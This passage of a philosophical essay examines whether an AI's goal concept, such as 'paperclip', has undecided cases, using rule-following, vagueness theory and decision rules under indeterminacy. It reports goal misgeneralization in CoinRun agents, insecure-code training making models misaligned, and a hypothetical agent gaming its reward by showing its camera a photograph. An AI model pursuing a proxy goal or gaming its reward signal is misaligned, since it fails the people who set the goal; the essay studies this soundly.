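LaPorte thinks that scientists often decide on the boundaries of natural-kind words, whereas externalists say that scientists discover them. One of his cases is the guinea pig. In 1996 some biologists concluded that every common ancestor of mice and guinea pigs was also an ancestor of primates, and announced that guinea pigs were not rodents. Given the same facts about ancestry, they could also have counted primates as rodents, or kept calling guinea pigs rodents and accepted that rodents don't form a single branch of the evolutionary tree. LaPorte argues that the earlier use of "rodent" didn't make any of these conclusions quite right or quite wrong. He concludes that the biologists changed the meaning of "rodent" in a way that made "guinea pigs are not rodents" true, rather than discovering that it was true.

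Schloeder notes that taxonomists have since gone back to classing guinea pigs as rodents. Later genetic studies put guinea pigs on the same branch as mice, so biologists no longer face the choice. LaPorte's argument still stands as a claim about what biologists would have been free to say if the 1996 conclusion had been correct.

That freedom has limits. A Metapsychology review of LaPorte's book notes that we could decide whether to call whales fish, but we couldn't rightly call them rodents. Scientists don't seem to make these decisions by a consistent policy, either. Experts persuaded the public that whales aren't fish, but when jade turned out to be two different minerals, people went on calling both jade. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews also doubts LaPorte's idea that our concepts constantly tend to become more determinate, and can't see what anyone would gain by learning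 to call birds dinosaurs.

Schloeder has a better example, because it concerns a chemical element, and externalism looks strongest for kinds like that. In 1913, Frederick Soddy reported that ten places in the periodic table contained more than forty substances. Substances that shared a place reacted the same way but had different atomic weights. One of them was Radium G, a decay product of radium. Its calculated weight was 206.0, compared with 207.1 for ordinary lead, and no chemical process could separate the two. Soddy predicted that such decay products would turn out to be lead. His colleague Alexander Russell thought Radium G was a different element that chemists couldn't separate from lead.

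We now say that Radium G is an isotope of lead, but Schloeder finds no sign that anyone at the time argued about what lead really was. For about ten years, scientists spoke both of isotopes of one element and of several isotopic elements, often interchangeably. They eventually settled on the first, apparently because it was more convenient. If "lead" had always referred to everything with the same inner constitution as the original samples, then Radium G was already lead, and scientists ought to have cared about that fact. Instead, they behaved as though there was nothing to find out. Schloeder concludes that the earlier meaning of "lead" left open whether Radium G was lead.

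This is partly an argument from silence. An externalist could reply that chemists found it convenient to go by a substance's place in the periodic table because that place explains how the substance reacts, which is also a good reason to think it corresponds to the more natural property. So "lead" might have meant the element all along, and chemists might have followed that meaning without needing to argue about it. This seems about as plausible as Schloeder's account, and we probably can't tell from the historical record which is right.

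Shapiro and Roberts object to giving scientific classification this authority. Putnam himself wrote that a property's importance depends on our interests, though he thought the important properties are normally structural. Shapiro and Roberts agree that scientific purposes matter but deny that they are the only ones that do. They also ask how we can tell whether a word is supposed to stand for a natural kind, and whose intentions count. A company that makes drill bits might count lonsdaleite as diamond if it turned out to be hard enough, while a jeweller might not, without either being mistaken about carbon.

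People who want a paperclip for some further purpose can use that purpose to settle whether an unclear case counts as one. A paperclip maximiser has no further purpose for paperclips, so it can't use one to find out whether the welded clip counts.

### What the exposure view needs

The exposure view is about particular goals, and it requires only that a goal's concept left some cases undecided before the agent's ontology changed. Defending it therefore doesn't require refuting externalism in general. If "gold" really does refer to whatever has 79 protons, then a goal about gold had fewer undecided cases than it appeared to have, but this doesn't affect the goal of making paperclips.

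Externalists can also accept some latent indeterminacy. LaPorte keeps a version of their theory and says its job is to recognise just as much indeterminacy as the language really contains. In 1973, Hartry Field proposed that Newton's word "mass" partially referred to both rest mass and relativistic mass. As Schloeder explains, a simple statement about mass is then true if it is true of both quantities, so Newton could say many true things about mass although nothing settled which one he meant. (Schloeder thinks that even this fixes too much about how the word applies, but the exposure view doesn't depend on that.)

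Epistemicism is different because it applies to every concept. If Williamson is right about bivalence, the exposure view is false as it stands, since no goal has any indeterminacy to expose. The creation view is then false too, because the new cases also have definite answers. The middle square of de Blanc's corridor either satisfies the old goal or doesn't, and the same is true of a pair of carbon atoms with no definite distance between them. An epistemicist could still accept a weaker version of the exposure view, in which the shift reveals more cases of the kind of ignorance the agent already had about the welded clip.

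## Can a machine that classifies every input have undecided cases?

Epistemicists think one of the 541 wires is the first paperclip, although nobody can find out which. If an AI's goal is a computer program, we can find out by showing the program all 541 wires and noting the first one that gets a yes. If that's wire 397, it doesn't matter whether the English word "paperclip" has a boundary there, because the AI relies on the program.

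One objection to the exposure view is that a program or trained network returns an output for every input it accepts. If an AI uses a network to score objects and then makes whatever scores highest, the network will score both the welded clip and the one-millimetre clip, even if English speakers have never decided what to call them. On this view, the AI's goal had no gaps for a new ontology to expose, so any gaps that appear later must come from the shift.

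### Plus and quus

The objection treats an output as if it were automatically a correct answer. In a 1982 book on Wittgenstein, Saul Kripke raised a puzzle about what makes an answer correct. Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57. Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant a different function, quus:

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

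If so, you should have answered 5. Every sum you have ever done fits this suggestion, though Kripke agrees that it is crazy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains that the sceptic is asking which fact about you made it true that you meant plus. She isn't questioning your memory or the truths of arithmetic.

You could reply that you were disposed to say 125 even before anyone asked. The objection about machines relies on the same idea, since a trained network is in effect a large set of dispositions to respond to inputs. But you have no disposition to add two numbers so long that you would die before you finished reading them, so the sceptic can redefine quus to differ from plus only for those numbers. People are also disposed to make mistakes, as the teaching handout *Meaning and Rule-Following* points out. If you regularly forget to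 carry in long sums, your dispositions fit a function that leaves out those carries, but we would still say that you were adding badly rather than computing that function correctly.

Kripke thought the puzzle applied to machines too. Burgess (2016), in *Kripke on Functionalism*, reports the argument from a 1984 lecture. Let "nultiplication" be the function that gives the product of two numbers below some enormous N and zero otherwise. No calculator will ever receive an input that large, so its record fits nultiplication as well as multiplication. Appealing to what the calculator would do with larger numbers if it never broke down doesn't help, because a machine breaks down when it fails to do what it is supposed to do, and this depends on which program we take it to be running. The designers' intentions settle that for an ordinary calculator, but if the same object had fallen from the sky,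 its gears and circuits wouldn't settle it.

*Kripke on functionalism and automata* disputes this. It defends the standard account of what it is for a physical system to compute a function, and argues that the account escapes Kripke's criticism without circularity. Even if that's right and physics settles which function a network computes, we would know only what the network will output for the welded clip, not whether that output is correct. We can call a high score for a hairpin on a dark table a mistake only because something other than the network's output determines what counts as a paperclip.

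Language models give a more realistic example. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) reports tests of models on addition. The models were almost always right when the numbers were no longer than those in training, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. Kripke's puzzle is somewhat different, because it would remain even if a model added perfectly up to a million digits. But the tests show that always returning an output can mean little, since a model that gets a long sum wrong still returns an answer, and nobody would treat that answer as a decision about what the sum is.

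A defender of the objection can replace "paperclip" with "paperclip*", defined as anything the network scores above 0.5. The hairpin is then a paperclip*, and the network can't be wrong about it. This is fair because the orthogonality thesis is about more or less any goal, and paperclips* are no more arbitrary than paperclips. An AI that maximised paperclips* would be no use to anyone who wanted paperclips, but its goal would apparently have no undecided cases.

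### Which inputs?

Even paperclips* have undecided cases if the network doesn't accept every state that matters as input. Many networks take only images of a fixed size. One set of maze-running agents, discussed later, takes images of 128 by 128 pixels, with three colour values per pixel. If each value has 256 levels, there are 256^49,152 possible images. The network returns an output for every one of them, but it accepts nothing else. If the goal is only to receive high-scoring images, it stays defined after any change of ontology, as reward signals do, but the AI could achieve it by holding a photograph in front of its camera.

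If the goal is about objects, the network may not give each object a single answer. It might score the welded clip at 0.9 from the front and 0.2 from the side, where the weld is easier to see. Each photograph has a definite score, but we can't say whether the clip is a paperclip* until somebody adds a rule, such as averaging the scores or using only front views.

A network could instead examine the AI's model of the world, as Yudkowsky's soul detector does. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* points out that a paperclip maximiser's world model then has to include paperclips. The essay distinguishes an ontic shift, in which an agent comes to believe in some particular thing, such as a dog called Fido, from an ontological shift, in which it accepts or rejects a whole class of things. An ontic shift gives the network one more object of a familiar type, while an ontological shift can give it something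 that isn't a possible input.

Suppose the network takes a list of atoms and their positions. After the AI adopts quantum physics, its model contains a wave function, which doesn't give each atom a position. A program that expects the list will probably stop with an error. Somebody could write a converter from wave functions to lists of atoms, but this converter would be the translation φ, and the choice of converter would help determine which new states count.

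The new states may instead happen to fit the old format, which could be worse. A thermostat that turns on the heating below 20 degrees Celsius still has an output for every reading if the readings are in Fahrenheit. But when the room is at 10 degrees Celsius, the reading is 50, so the heating stays off.

If the designers chose a format that covers every future ontology, such as computer programs that simulate possible worlds, the network would return a score for any world the AI might come to believe in. In this sense, a change in ontology couldn't create gaps. But the network would have trained on hardly any of these worlds, and its scores for the rest would be like the models' answers to sums that were too long for them.

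### The coin at the end of the level

The question of whether an AI's goal has gaps could be about what the designers meant, what the training data determine, or what the network computes. A well-known experiment shows how these can differ.

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin at the right end. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which introduced the game, describes the goal as collecting "the single coin that lies at the end of the level". In every level, going to the coin and going to the end were the same thing.

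In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 such levels for 200 million time steps. It got a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent kept its abilities in the new levels but used them to pursue the wrong goal.

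The agent did sometimes get the coin. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way got it in 59.13% of the levels where the coin had been moved. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, so the trained agent probably ran into most of its coins by accident.

The designers' goal was clear, since they rewarded the agent for reaching the coin and would have done so wherever the coin was. But the training data fitted "reach the coin" and "go right" equally well. The agent went right, so its behaviour was definite, but this doesn't show that the data had given it a definite goal, or that such a goal was the one the designers had in mind.

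When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level, and the agent learned to find them anywhere. Those data still fit more than one rule, including "go to the coin if it's in the rightmost fifth, and otherwise go to the end", which is a kind of quus. The network extended the pattern as we would because of how networks learn.

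The network's own goal is also less clear than it looks. The agent had two parts, an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated how much reward to expect. The critic's estimates were highest near the wall at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, moving away from where the critic's estimates were highest. The actor's behaviour fits the goal "go right", while the critic's estimates fit "be at the wall". Every output of both parts was definite, but we'd have to choose between the parts before we could say what the agent's goal was.

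A paperclip network could combine definite and indefinite answers in other ways:

| Case | What the designers meant | What the training data fix | What the network computes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun with the coin moved | reach the coin | nothing, since both goals fit | go right |
| Welded clip, after training on photographs of ordinary clips and clothes pegs | nothing definite | nothing, since both answers fit | a score for each photograph |
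| Welded clip, after an annotator labelled one "paperclip" | nothing definite | this clip counts | probably a high score |

The objection from total classifiers is about the last column, and it is largely right for inputs in the network's format. But the exposure view could still be true of the goal the designers meant to give the AI.

### Same training, different goals

Researchers have studied the effect more systematically since the CoinRun experiment. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects, such as a red cross, in mazes. Each agent had either one goal object or two in succession. Brown and Young then put two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. They tried all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including some with colours and shapes that no agent had trained on.

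The training did not specify how an agent should choose between two objects. Brown and Young still predicted the more frequent choice correctly for 89.73% of held-out pairs by giving each object a single score and using the difference between scores. This is good evidence for part of the objection, since it shows that a network can have quite orderly preferences about cases its training never settled.

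Brown and Young's agents mostly chose objects more by shape than by colour. In an earlier maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, and it went for the gem 89% of the time. In both experiments the training left the choice between colour and shape open, so other features of the set-up must have decided it. Brown and Young also found that goals from the first stage of training persisted through the second, and that swapping the two stages could change an agent's final preference.

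Networks trained on much the same data can compute different functions, even if they differ only in their random starting values and the order of the data. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 small language models that differed only in these two ways on statements about the positions of cities. The models ended up about equally good at predicting the training text. Yang and Park then taught them to estimate angles between lines that join cities, using questions whose cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The median model got 89% of new questions of this kind right, but on questions that mixed the two groups, the models' accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%. This experiment tested the models' skill and not their goals.

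*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports a result more closely related to goals. Training a language model on insecure code can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. When copies of a model saved at different points in its development received this training, some became more misaligned and others slightly safer.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) recommends that designers address this by changing the training objective. Suppose the coin is out of place in one level in a thousand. An agent that always goes right loses at most 0.01 points per level on average, so ordinary training gives it little reason to change. But in its worst level it scores 0 when it could have scored 10. Minimax regret training tries to make this worst shortfall as small as possible, so the rare level matters a great deal. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation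 can occur under the ordinary objective but not under this one, though current methods don't always find the minimax regret policy. The method also needs at least one possible level in which the two goals call for different actions, and designers can't include such a level for a difference they haven't thought of.

Another option is to give the network an explanation as well as examples. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) describes work in which researchers first train a model on documents stating the principles they want, so that it generalises better from later training. This is like telling de Blanc's agent that its goal is the second square from the left, instead of just giving it four numbers. The explanation may settle more cases, but only as far as the wording of the principles settles them.

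### Does every case have a true answer?

AI researchers have argued about whether there is a complete classification for a network to learn. The dispute began with *implications of automated ontology identification*, a LessWrong post about a problem set by the Alignment Research Center. In the problem, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, forecasts what the cameras will show, perhaps using concepts that no human has. Another part, the reporter, uses the predictor's internal computations to answer "Is the diamond in the vault?" Humans can supply correct answers only for easy cases.

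The post describes what would follow if we had a method that always found a good reporter. Such a reporter would never answer yes when the true answer was no, and it would correctly answer yes in at least one case outside the easy set. We could then add that case to the easy set, train again and repeat. If the process never got stuck, we would eventually have correct answers to every case under consideration.

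The poster found no contradiction in this but thought it was too good to be true. Suppose a surgical robot turns your dog into its own mirror image, down to the molecules. All its organs work, but it can't digest any food on Earth, so it will starve. Is the dog still healthy? The same change to a diamond wouldn't matter to us. To tell these cases apart, the reporter would need to learn what we value about dogs and diamonds, and it's hard to see how it could do that from a limited set of easy factual questions.

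The argument assumes that every case has a true answer, yes or no. The poster defended this assumption in the comments, saying that without a true boundary there would be no fact of the matter, and asked how any safety guarantee would then be possible. A commenter replied that the assumption is "the whole ball game". The true function might be partial, in which case the reporter could answer "ambiguous" when, for example, someone has taken the diamond apart and reassembled it molecule by molecule.

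A safety guarantee is still possible then, because a partial function has values in the cases it covers. We can require the reporter to answer yes only if the true function has the value yes. A reporter that answers yes in an undecided case breaks this rule as clearly as one that answers yes when the diamond is gone. Repeated training could at best find all the cases that have an answer. Another commenter noticed that the post set aside ambiguous cases at the start, such as a diamond ground to dust and left in the vault, but seemed to count similar cases when it drew its conclusion.

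The poster argues more convincingly that examples alone don't determine when a system should decline to answer. At a paragliding event, the organisers distinguished licensed pilots from unlicensed ones, until a very experienced pilot arrived from abroad without a local licence. A commenter suggested that a system could detect that licences and experience always went together in its examples, and decline to answer when they didn't. But if the unlicensed beginners all happened to be called John, Sarah or Kelly, those names would also go together with inexperience, and the examples don't show which of these correlations should matter.

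Still, the commenter's proposal shows that a program can have an output for every input and also represent a concept with gaps, if it can return "undecided" as well as yes and no. It could return "undecided" for the welded clip, for example.

### Models and the middle ground

Language models can give this third answer, but the ones that researchers have tested often don't. *Neither True nor False* (Nakshbandi, An and colleagues, 2026) used sentences about groups. If three of five patients improved, linguists commonly hold that "The patients improved" and "The patients didn't improve" are both neither true nor false. This gap comes from the grammar of "the patients" rather than from vagueness or open texture, since we know exactly how many patients improved. The sentences still test whether a model can recognise a case that is neither a yes nor a no.

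Seven models, small by current standards at 7 to 9 billion parameters, chose between "true", "false" and "neither". They were nearly perfect on sentences with "all" and "not all". But the best of them answered "neither" to both halves of a pair in only 15% of scenarios, and the average was 5%. Four of the models most often called both sentences false. Explaining the rule raised one model's rate of answering "neither" to both sentences from 1% of scenarios to 56%, but it raised another's rate of calling both false from 54% to 99%.

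*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes a general risk that a model may settle on one reading of a word like "harmful" where people would see several. The model's answer then looks like a fact about what the word means.

A model also doesn't always give the same answer. In *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (2026), Claude Haiku had to turn words like "slightly" into numbers. It kept the rough order of the words but lost the finer distinctions. When an instruction came close to the limit of what was possible, it switched between acting, hedging and doing nothing. *VAQUUM* (2025) tested models that handle both images and text on phrases such as "many horses". The models matched human judgments to some extent, but how closely depended on the testing method. To infer a model's boundary for "many" from its outputs, we would first have to decide which testing method to rely on.

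## How can an agent pursue a goal that has undecided cases?

An AI whose classifier returns "undecided" for some object still has to act. It can use its metal to make more of these objects or use it for something else. If it always uses the metal for something else, it is treating the objects as worthless. So an agent whose goal has undecided cases needs a rule for choosing what to do, as well as a rule for classifying objects.

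### Better on every sharpening

One way to build such a rule is to extend the supervaluationists' test from statements to goals. A statement passes the test if it is true on every sharpening, meaning every way of making its vague words precise. Kit Fine, who gave the classic defence of the test in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975), considers a blob on the border between pink and red that is also a borderline case of "small". "The blob is pink and red" is false, because no sharpening puts the blob in both colours. "The blob is pink and small" is undecided, because it is true on some sharpenings and false on others. If we just labelled "pink", "red" and "small" as indefinite here and calculated each sentence's truth value from the labels, we would have to treat the two sentences alike.

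Connections like this matter for goals too. Suppose an AI has to make paperclips without producing scrap, where scrap is any metal object that isn't a paperclip. It may be undecided whether a tiny clip is a paperclip or scrap, but every sharpening of "paperclip" makes it one or the other. So the AI can't ignore a million tiny clips on the ground that they are neither.

*Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy* (J. Robert G. Williams, 2014) represents a vague desire as a set of utility functions, one for each way of making the desire precise. The most cautious decision rule ranks one option above another only if it has higher utility on every function in the set. This preserves every ranking that the goal settles, but it leaves two options unranked whenever the functions order them differently.

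The method also requires a list of sharpenings, or ways of making the language precise, and because of open texture we can't be sure that any list is complete. Fine doesn't require a sharpening to be expressible in any particular language, but an agent can calculate only with the sharpenings it can represent.

### One tonne of steel

Suppose an AI has one tonne of steel and the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. On reading 1 of "paperclip", a paperclip weighs at least 1 gram. On reading 2, it weighs at least 0.1 grams. Nothing in the use of the word favours either reading. (Real usage probably allows many more readings, but two are enough to cause trouble.)

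Under plan A, the agent makes a million clips that weigh 1 gram each, and they all count on both readings. Under plan B, it makes ten million clips that weigh 0.1 grams each, and they count only on reading 2. So A is better on reading 1, B is better on reading 2, and the cautious rule doesn't rank them.

The rule doesn't rank any mixture of the two plans either, because each gram of steel that the AI moves from small clips to large ones raises the score on reading 1 and lowers it on reading 2. The rule does exclude leaving the steel in the yard, and it excludes making 2-gram clips, which would score only half a million on both readings. But it still allows every split between 1-gram and 0.1-gram clips.

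The AI could try combining the readings by averaging the two counts. It could also divide each count by the highest count possible on that reading, so that every score lies between 0 and 1, and then average the scores. Or it could choose the plan whose lower normalised score is highest.

| Plan | Count on reading 1 | Count on reading 2 | Average count | Average normalised score | Lower normalised score |
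|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: all 1 g clips | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| B: all 0.1 g clips | 0 | 10,000,000 | 5,000,000 | 0.50 | 0 |
| C: 52.6% of the steel in 1 g clips | 526,316 | 5,263,158 | 2,894,737 | 0.526 | 0.526 |

To find plan C, let x be the share of steel that goes into 1-gram clips. The normalised score is x on reading 1 and 0.1x + (1 − x), or 1 − 0.9x, on reading 2. As x rises, the first score rises and the second falls, so the lower of the two is highest when they are equal. Setting x = 1 − 0.9x gives x = 1/1.9, or about 52.6%.

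Plan B has the highest average count, A the highest average normalised score and C the highest minimum. Other reasonable rules lead to different plans. For example, to minimise its largest shortfall in raw paperclip count, the AI would put exactly 10% of the steel into 1-gram clips and fall 900,000 short of the maximum on each reading.

To average raw counts, we have to assume that one more paperclip on reading 1 matters exactly as much as one more on reading 2. That may be sensible, since the goal is to make as many paperclips as possible and both readings count paperclips, but it is an addition to the goal. The scale of a utility function is arbitrary, so we can multiply every score on reading 1 by ten without changing how good each plan is relative to the others on that reading. A then averages 5.5 million and beats B.

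Averaging raw counts also gives the most permissive reading a lot of influence. If we add a third reading, on which a paperclip needs to weigh only 0.01 grams, a plan to make only clips of that weight scores 0 on the first two readings and 100 million on the third, for an average of about 33 million. Plan B now averages 6.7 million. So somebody has to decide which readings are reasonable enough to include before the AI averages them, and that question may have undecided cases of its own.

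Strong optimisation causes all of this, even without any new physics. If a paperclip has to weigh at least m grams, a tonne of steel makes at most 1,000,000/m of them, and the AI reaches that number only by making every clip exactly as light as the reading allows. So on any reading, its best clips are ones that a slightly stricter reading would reject. An AI that only had to make 10,000 paperclips could use 10 kilograms of steel, make them all at 1 gram and succeed on both readings. "Paperclip" would have the same undecided cases, but the AI would have no reason to make any of them.

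### Nothing to find out

A simpler method is to give each of the two readings a probability of one half and maximise the expected number of paperclips. This is the same calculation as averaging the raw counts, and it favours plan B. But a probability of one half normally means that the AI doesn't know which reading is true.

Williams separates the two situations with an example from the metaphysician Peter van Inwagen. Alpha, who cares only about himself, is about to enter a machine, the Cabinet. Someone called Omega will come out, and the machine will change Alpha just enough to make it indeterminate whether Omega is Alpha. A broker offers to pay Omega thousands of dollars if Alpha hands over $100 now, which Alpha could spend on a last party instead. If Omega is Alpha, investing is worth 100 to Alpha and refusing is worth 10. If not, investing is worth −100 and refusing is worth −90.

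If a machine gave Alpha a 50% chance of coming through unharmed and otherwise replaced him with somebody else, investing would have an expected value of 0 and refusing −40, so Alpha should invest. With the Cabinet, Alpha may know exactly what will happen to every particle, and no further event determines whether he survives. The outcomes have the same values as before, but he has no probabilities to weight them by.

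In *Indeterminate Oughts*, a later paper about morality, Williams imagines that at a party you half-promised a friend your vote. You remember exactly what you said and how drunk you were, and it was a borderline case of promising. If you had forgotten what you said, you could ask the other guests. But in this case it seems out of place to look for evidence, or even to wonder or hope, because you know there is no fact to discover.

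In the steel example, if one of the two readings is correct and each has a 50% chance of being it, plan B would give the AI an expected 5 million paperclips. If the AI could learn the correct reading first, it would follow A half the time and B half the time, for an expected 5.5 million. It should therefore be willing to give up as many as half a million paperclips to find out. If the case is undecided, there is no correct reading to find, so any paperclips it gives up to look for one are wasted.

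Still, it is sometimes reasonable to assign probabilities to the readings, most clearly when somebody has settled the matter and the AI doesn't know the outcome, or when a standards body is about to publish a minimum weight. The AI is then uncertain about a ruling, which is an ordinary fact. Epistemicists think there is always a correct minimum weight. If they are right, both counts estimate the same number, so the problem about scales disappears, and B is the better plan unless the AI is at least 90% confident in reading 1. The AI still shouldn't pay for research, because epistemicists think nobody can find the boundary. Williams also allows that truth might come in degrees, so that "Alpha is Omega" might be half true.

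Williams also points out that even epistemicists must decide what sort of uncertainty this is. Suppose an outcome is worth 1 if a borderline condition holds and 0 if it doesn't, and the alternative is worth 0.8 for certain. If you are unsure of a fact, the outcome has an expected value of 0.5 at even odds, and you should take the alternative. But if you are unsure what is valuable, Williams thinks that this doubt shouldn't enter the calculation. The outcome then has an expected value of 1 or 0, and you can't tell which. Williams leans towards treating borderline cases as factual uncertainty but knows of no compelling argument for it. An AI unsure what counts as a paperclip seems to be unsure both of a fact and of what is valuable, since it values nothing but paperclips.

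So the AI could assign numbers to the readings without believing that one of them is true. The numbers would then be weights its designers chose, like those de Blanc's search produced for the middle square, rather than estimates.

### Choosing without hedging

Williams reaches a rule for undecided cases by elimination, assuming that epistemicism is false and truth doesn't come in degrees. If Alpha refuses the broker's offer however large the prize, he is treating Omega as somebody else, and if he accepts however small the prize, he is treating Omega as himself. If he accepts only above a certain prize, he is weighing the two readings against each other, which Williams thinks makes sense only for epistemicists and those who believe in degrees of truth. The remaining option is that Alpha would sometimes accept and sometimes refuse, even if he faced the same offer again with no memory of the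 last one.

A rule called Caprice allows this. It permits an act if and only if the act is best on at least one sharpening. A second rule, Randomize, adds that the agent should choose at random, giving each act a probability equal to the share of sharpenings on which it is best.

Caprice permits plans A and B but not plan C, which puts 52.6% of the steel into large clips. Plan C isn't best on either reading, and adding more minimum weights to the list wouldn't make it permissible, because on any one of them the best plan is to make every clip the same weight. Williams accepts a similar result in medicine. If a patient is borderline between life and death, doctors might have to choose between an expensive treatment, a cheap but mediocre one and no treatment. The expensive treatment is best if the patient is alive, and no treatment is best if the patient is dead. Doctors who were merely uncertain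 whether the patient was alive might sensibly compromise on the cheap treatment, but Williams's theory forbids that when it is indeterminate whether the patient is alive.

Many people will find this hard to accept. Bales (2017), in *Indeterminate permissibility and choiceworthy options*, also finds a more basic fault in Caprice. Suppose the AI has half a gram of steel beyond its tonne. It could make a million large clips and either throw the half-gram away or use it to make five small ones. The two plans tie for best on reading 1, but the second is better by five paperclips on reading 2. Caprice permits the first plan because it is best on one reading, but choosing it would be absurd. Bales concludes that we should never choose an option if another is at least as good on every reading and better on some.

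That condition removes the wasteful plan but doesn't settle whether to compromise. Bales suggests that people who reject compromise can keep Caprice and add the new condition, while people who accept compromise can add up each option's values across all the sharpenings and choose the option with the highest total. Allowing every compromise that passes the new condition would be too lenient, because some gain two cents on one reading and lose almost fifty dollars on the other. But Bales admits that anyone who adds up values has to explain where the values come from, and that giving all sharpenings equal weight is questionable. Both problems arise in the steel example. Horton and Ross, in *Evaluative Uncertainty and Permissible Preference*, propose that an option is permissible if it maximises expected utility relative to permissible preferences. The question then becomes which preferences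 are permissible.

An agent that chooses capriciously more than once can also end up worse off on every reading. Suppose the AI uses reading 2 on Monday and turns the whole tonne into small clips. On Tuesday it uses reading 1, on which small clips aren't paperclips, so it melts everything down, loses 2% of the steel and makes 980,000 large clips. Each step was best on the reading the AI was using, but following plan A from the start would have been better on both readings.

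Williams deals with a similar problem by having the agent rule out, each time it acts, every reading of its goal on which that act was wrong. Making small clips was wrong on reading 1, so on Tuesday only reading 2 is left and the AI keeps its small clips. We can treat the list of remaining readings as only a record of what the agent has done, or we can say that the agent has decided what counts, for no reason except that it had to act. If the AI does decide in this way, it ends with a more definite goal than it started with.

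In *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action Under Indeterminacy*, Moss (2015) objects to Williams's theory and defends alternatives on which what you should do at a given time doesn't depend on your past in this way. Moss compares agents torn between readings to agents torn between values that have no common measure. Williams also connects the two problems in *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*, arguing that choosing between conflicting values is a case of choosing under indeterminacy. If so, an AI that maximises "happiness" faces the same difficulty when one option gives people more life satisfaction and another gives them more positive emotion.

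Randomize also has an oddity that matters more for machines than for people. Under Randomize, the agent must choose at random between A and B but may not flip a coin to decide, because the coin flip is itself an option and is best on neither reading. For Williams, the difference shows up later, since someone who chooses has taken a side and someone who flips a coin has stayed neutral. In a computer program, both would probably call the same random number generator, and they would differ only in whether the program then ruled out a reading.

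### No vehicles in the park

Williams thinks the idea of making up one's mind suits indeterminacy in law particularly well. But judges usually give reasons for the reading they adopt rather than picking one at random, and legal philosophers have argued about where those reasons come from.

*Rethinking Hart* (Zeifert 2020) quotes H. L. A. Hart's famous 1958 example of a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly forbids cars, but it is unclear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart held that a general word has a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra of debatable cases". Cases in the penumbra, such as surrogate mothers, have some features of the standard case and lack others. They are less exotic than Waismann's cases, since anyone drafting a rule for a park could foresee a bicycle. Thornton notes that, for Hart, these gaps help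 explain what the higher courts are for. A judge applies the rule to cases in the core, but has some discretion in the penumbra and must make a choice that the words don't dictate.

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller replied in the same year that judges can't even identify the core without asking what a rule is for. Suppose local patriots want to put a truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. A truck is clearly a vehicle, but it's far from obvious that the rule forbids the memorial. In another of Fuller's examples, a rule makes it an offence to sleep in a railway station. One man nods off upright at three in the morning while waiting for a delayed train. Another has settled on a bench with a pillow and blanket but hasn't fallen asleep yet. Only the first man is asleep, but if the rule is meant to stop people from using the station as a bedroom, it was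 aimed at people like the second.

A rule's purpose doesn't settle every case. The park rule permits bicycles if its purpose is to keep the park quiet, but it may forbid them if its purpose is to protect people on foot. The council may have wanted both and never thought about the conflict. Still, the purpose gives a judge something to reason from, and Hart could agree that judges should use it in the penumbra. He and Fuller disagreed mainly about whether purpose also determines the clear cases.

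An office manager can apply Fuller's method to paperclips. If a 1-gram clip is 33 millimetres long, a 0.1-gram clip of the same proportions is about 15 millimetres. The manager wants clips that hold documents together, so she can try the smaller one on a few sheets of paper. If it slips off, it's no use to her, and she doesn't need to decide whether it counts as a paperclip.

### A goal with nothing behind it

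The paperclip maximiser can run the same test and see the clip slip off, but the result doesn't settle whether the clip counts as a paperclip. A purpose settles an undecided case by showing which answer better serves something else we want. A final goal isn't pursued for the sake of anything else, so its undecided cases can't be settled this way. An AI that made paperclips to earn money would find out which ones sell.

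The maximiser also can't argue that it should adopt reading 2 because it would then have more paperclips, because the two readings differ on whether ten million small clips are more paperclips than a million large ones. On reading 1, a maximiser that adopted reading 2 would make no paperclips.

One objection is that people can think sensibly about things they value for their own sake. Someone who values friendship as an end might wonder whether a person they know only online is a friend, and might consider what they get from the relationship and how it compares with others. They can do this because friendship is one of many things they care about, and a decision about it can fit better or worse with the rest. An AI with several final goals could do something similar. If it wanted to save electricity as well as make paperclips, and large clips took less energy to make, it would have a reason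 to follow plan A, although this wouldn't settle what a paperclip is. An AI whose only final goal is paperclips would have no such reason to choose one plan over the other.

Another limit of the argument is that it rules out only purpose as a source of answers. The use of the word, past explanations of it, or the nature of the samples could still settle a case, and the agent has to choose only when none of them does.

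A harder test is an AI that defers to its designers. They had a purpose in asking for paperclips even if the AI has none, so perhaps it can consult theirs. Consulting their purpose could mean two things.

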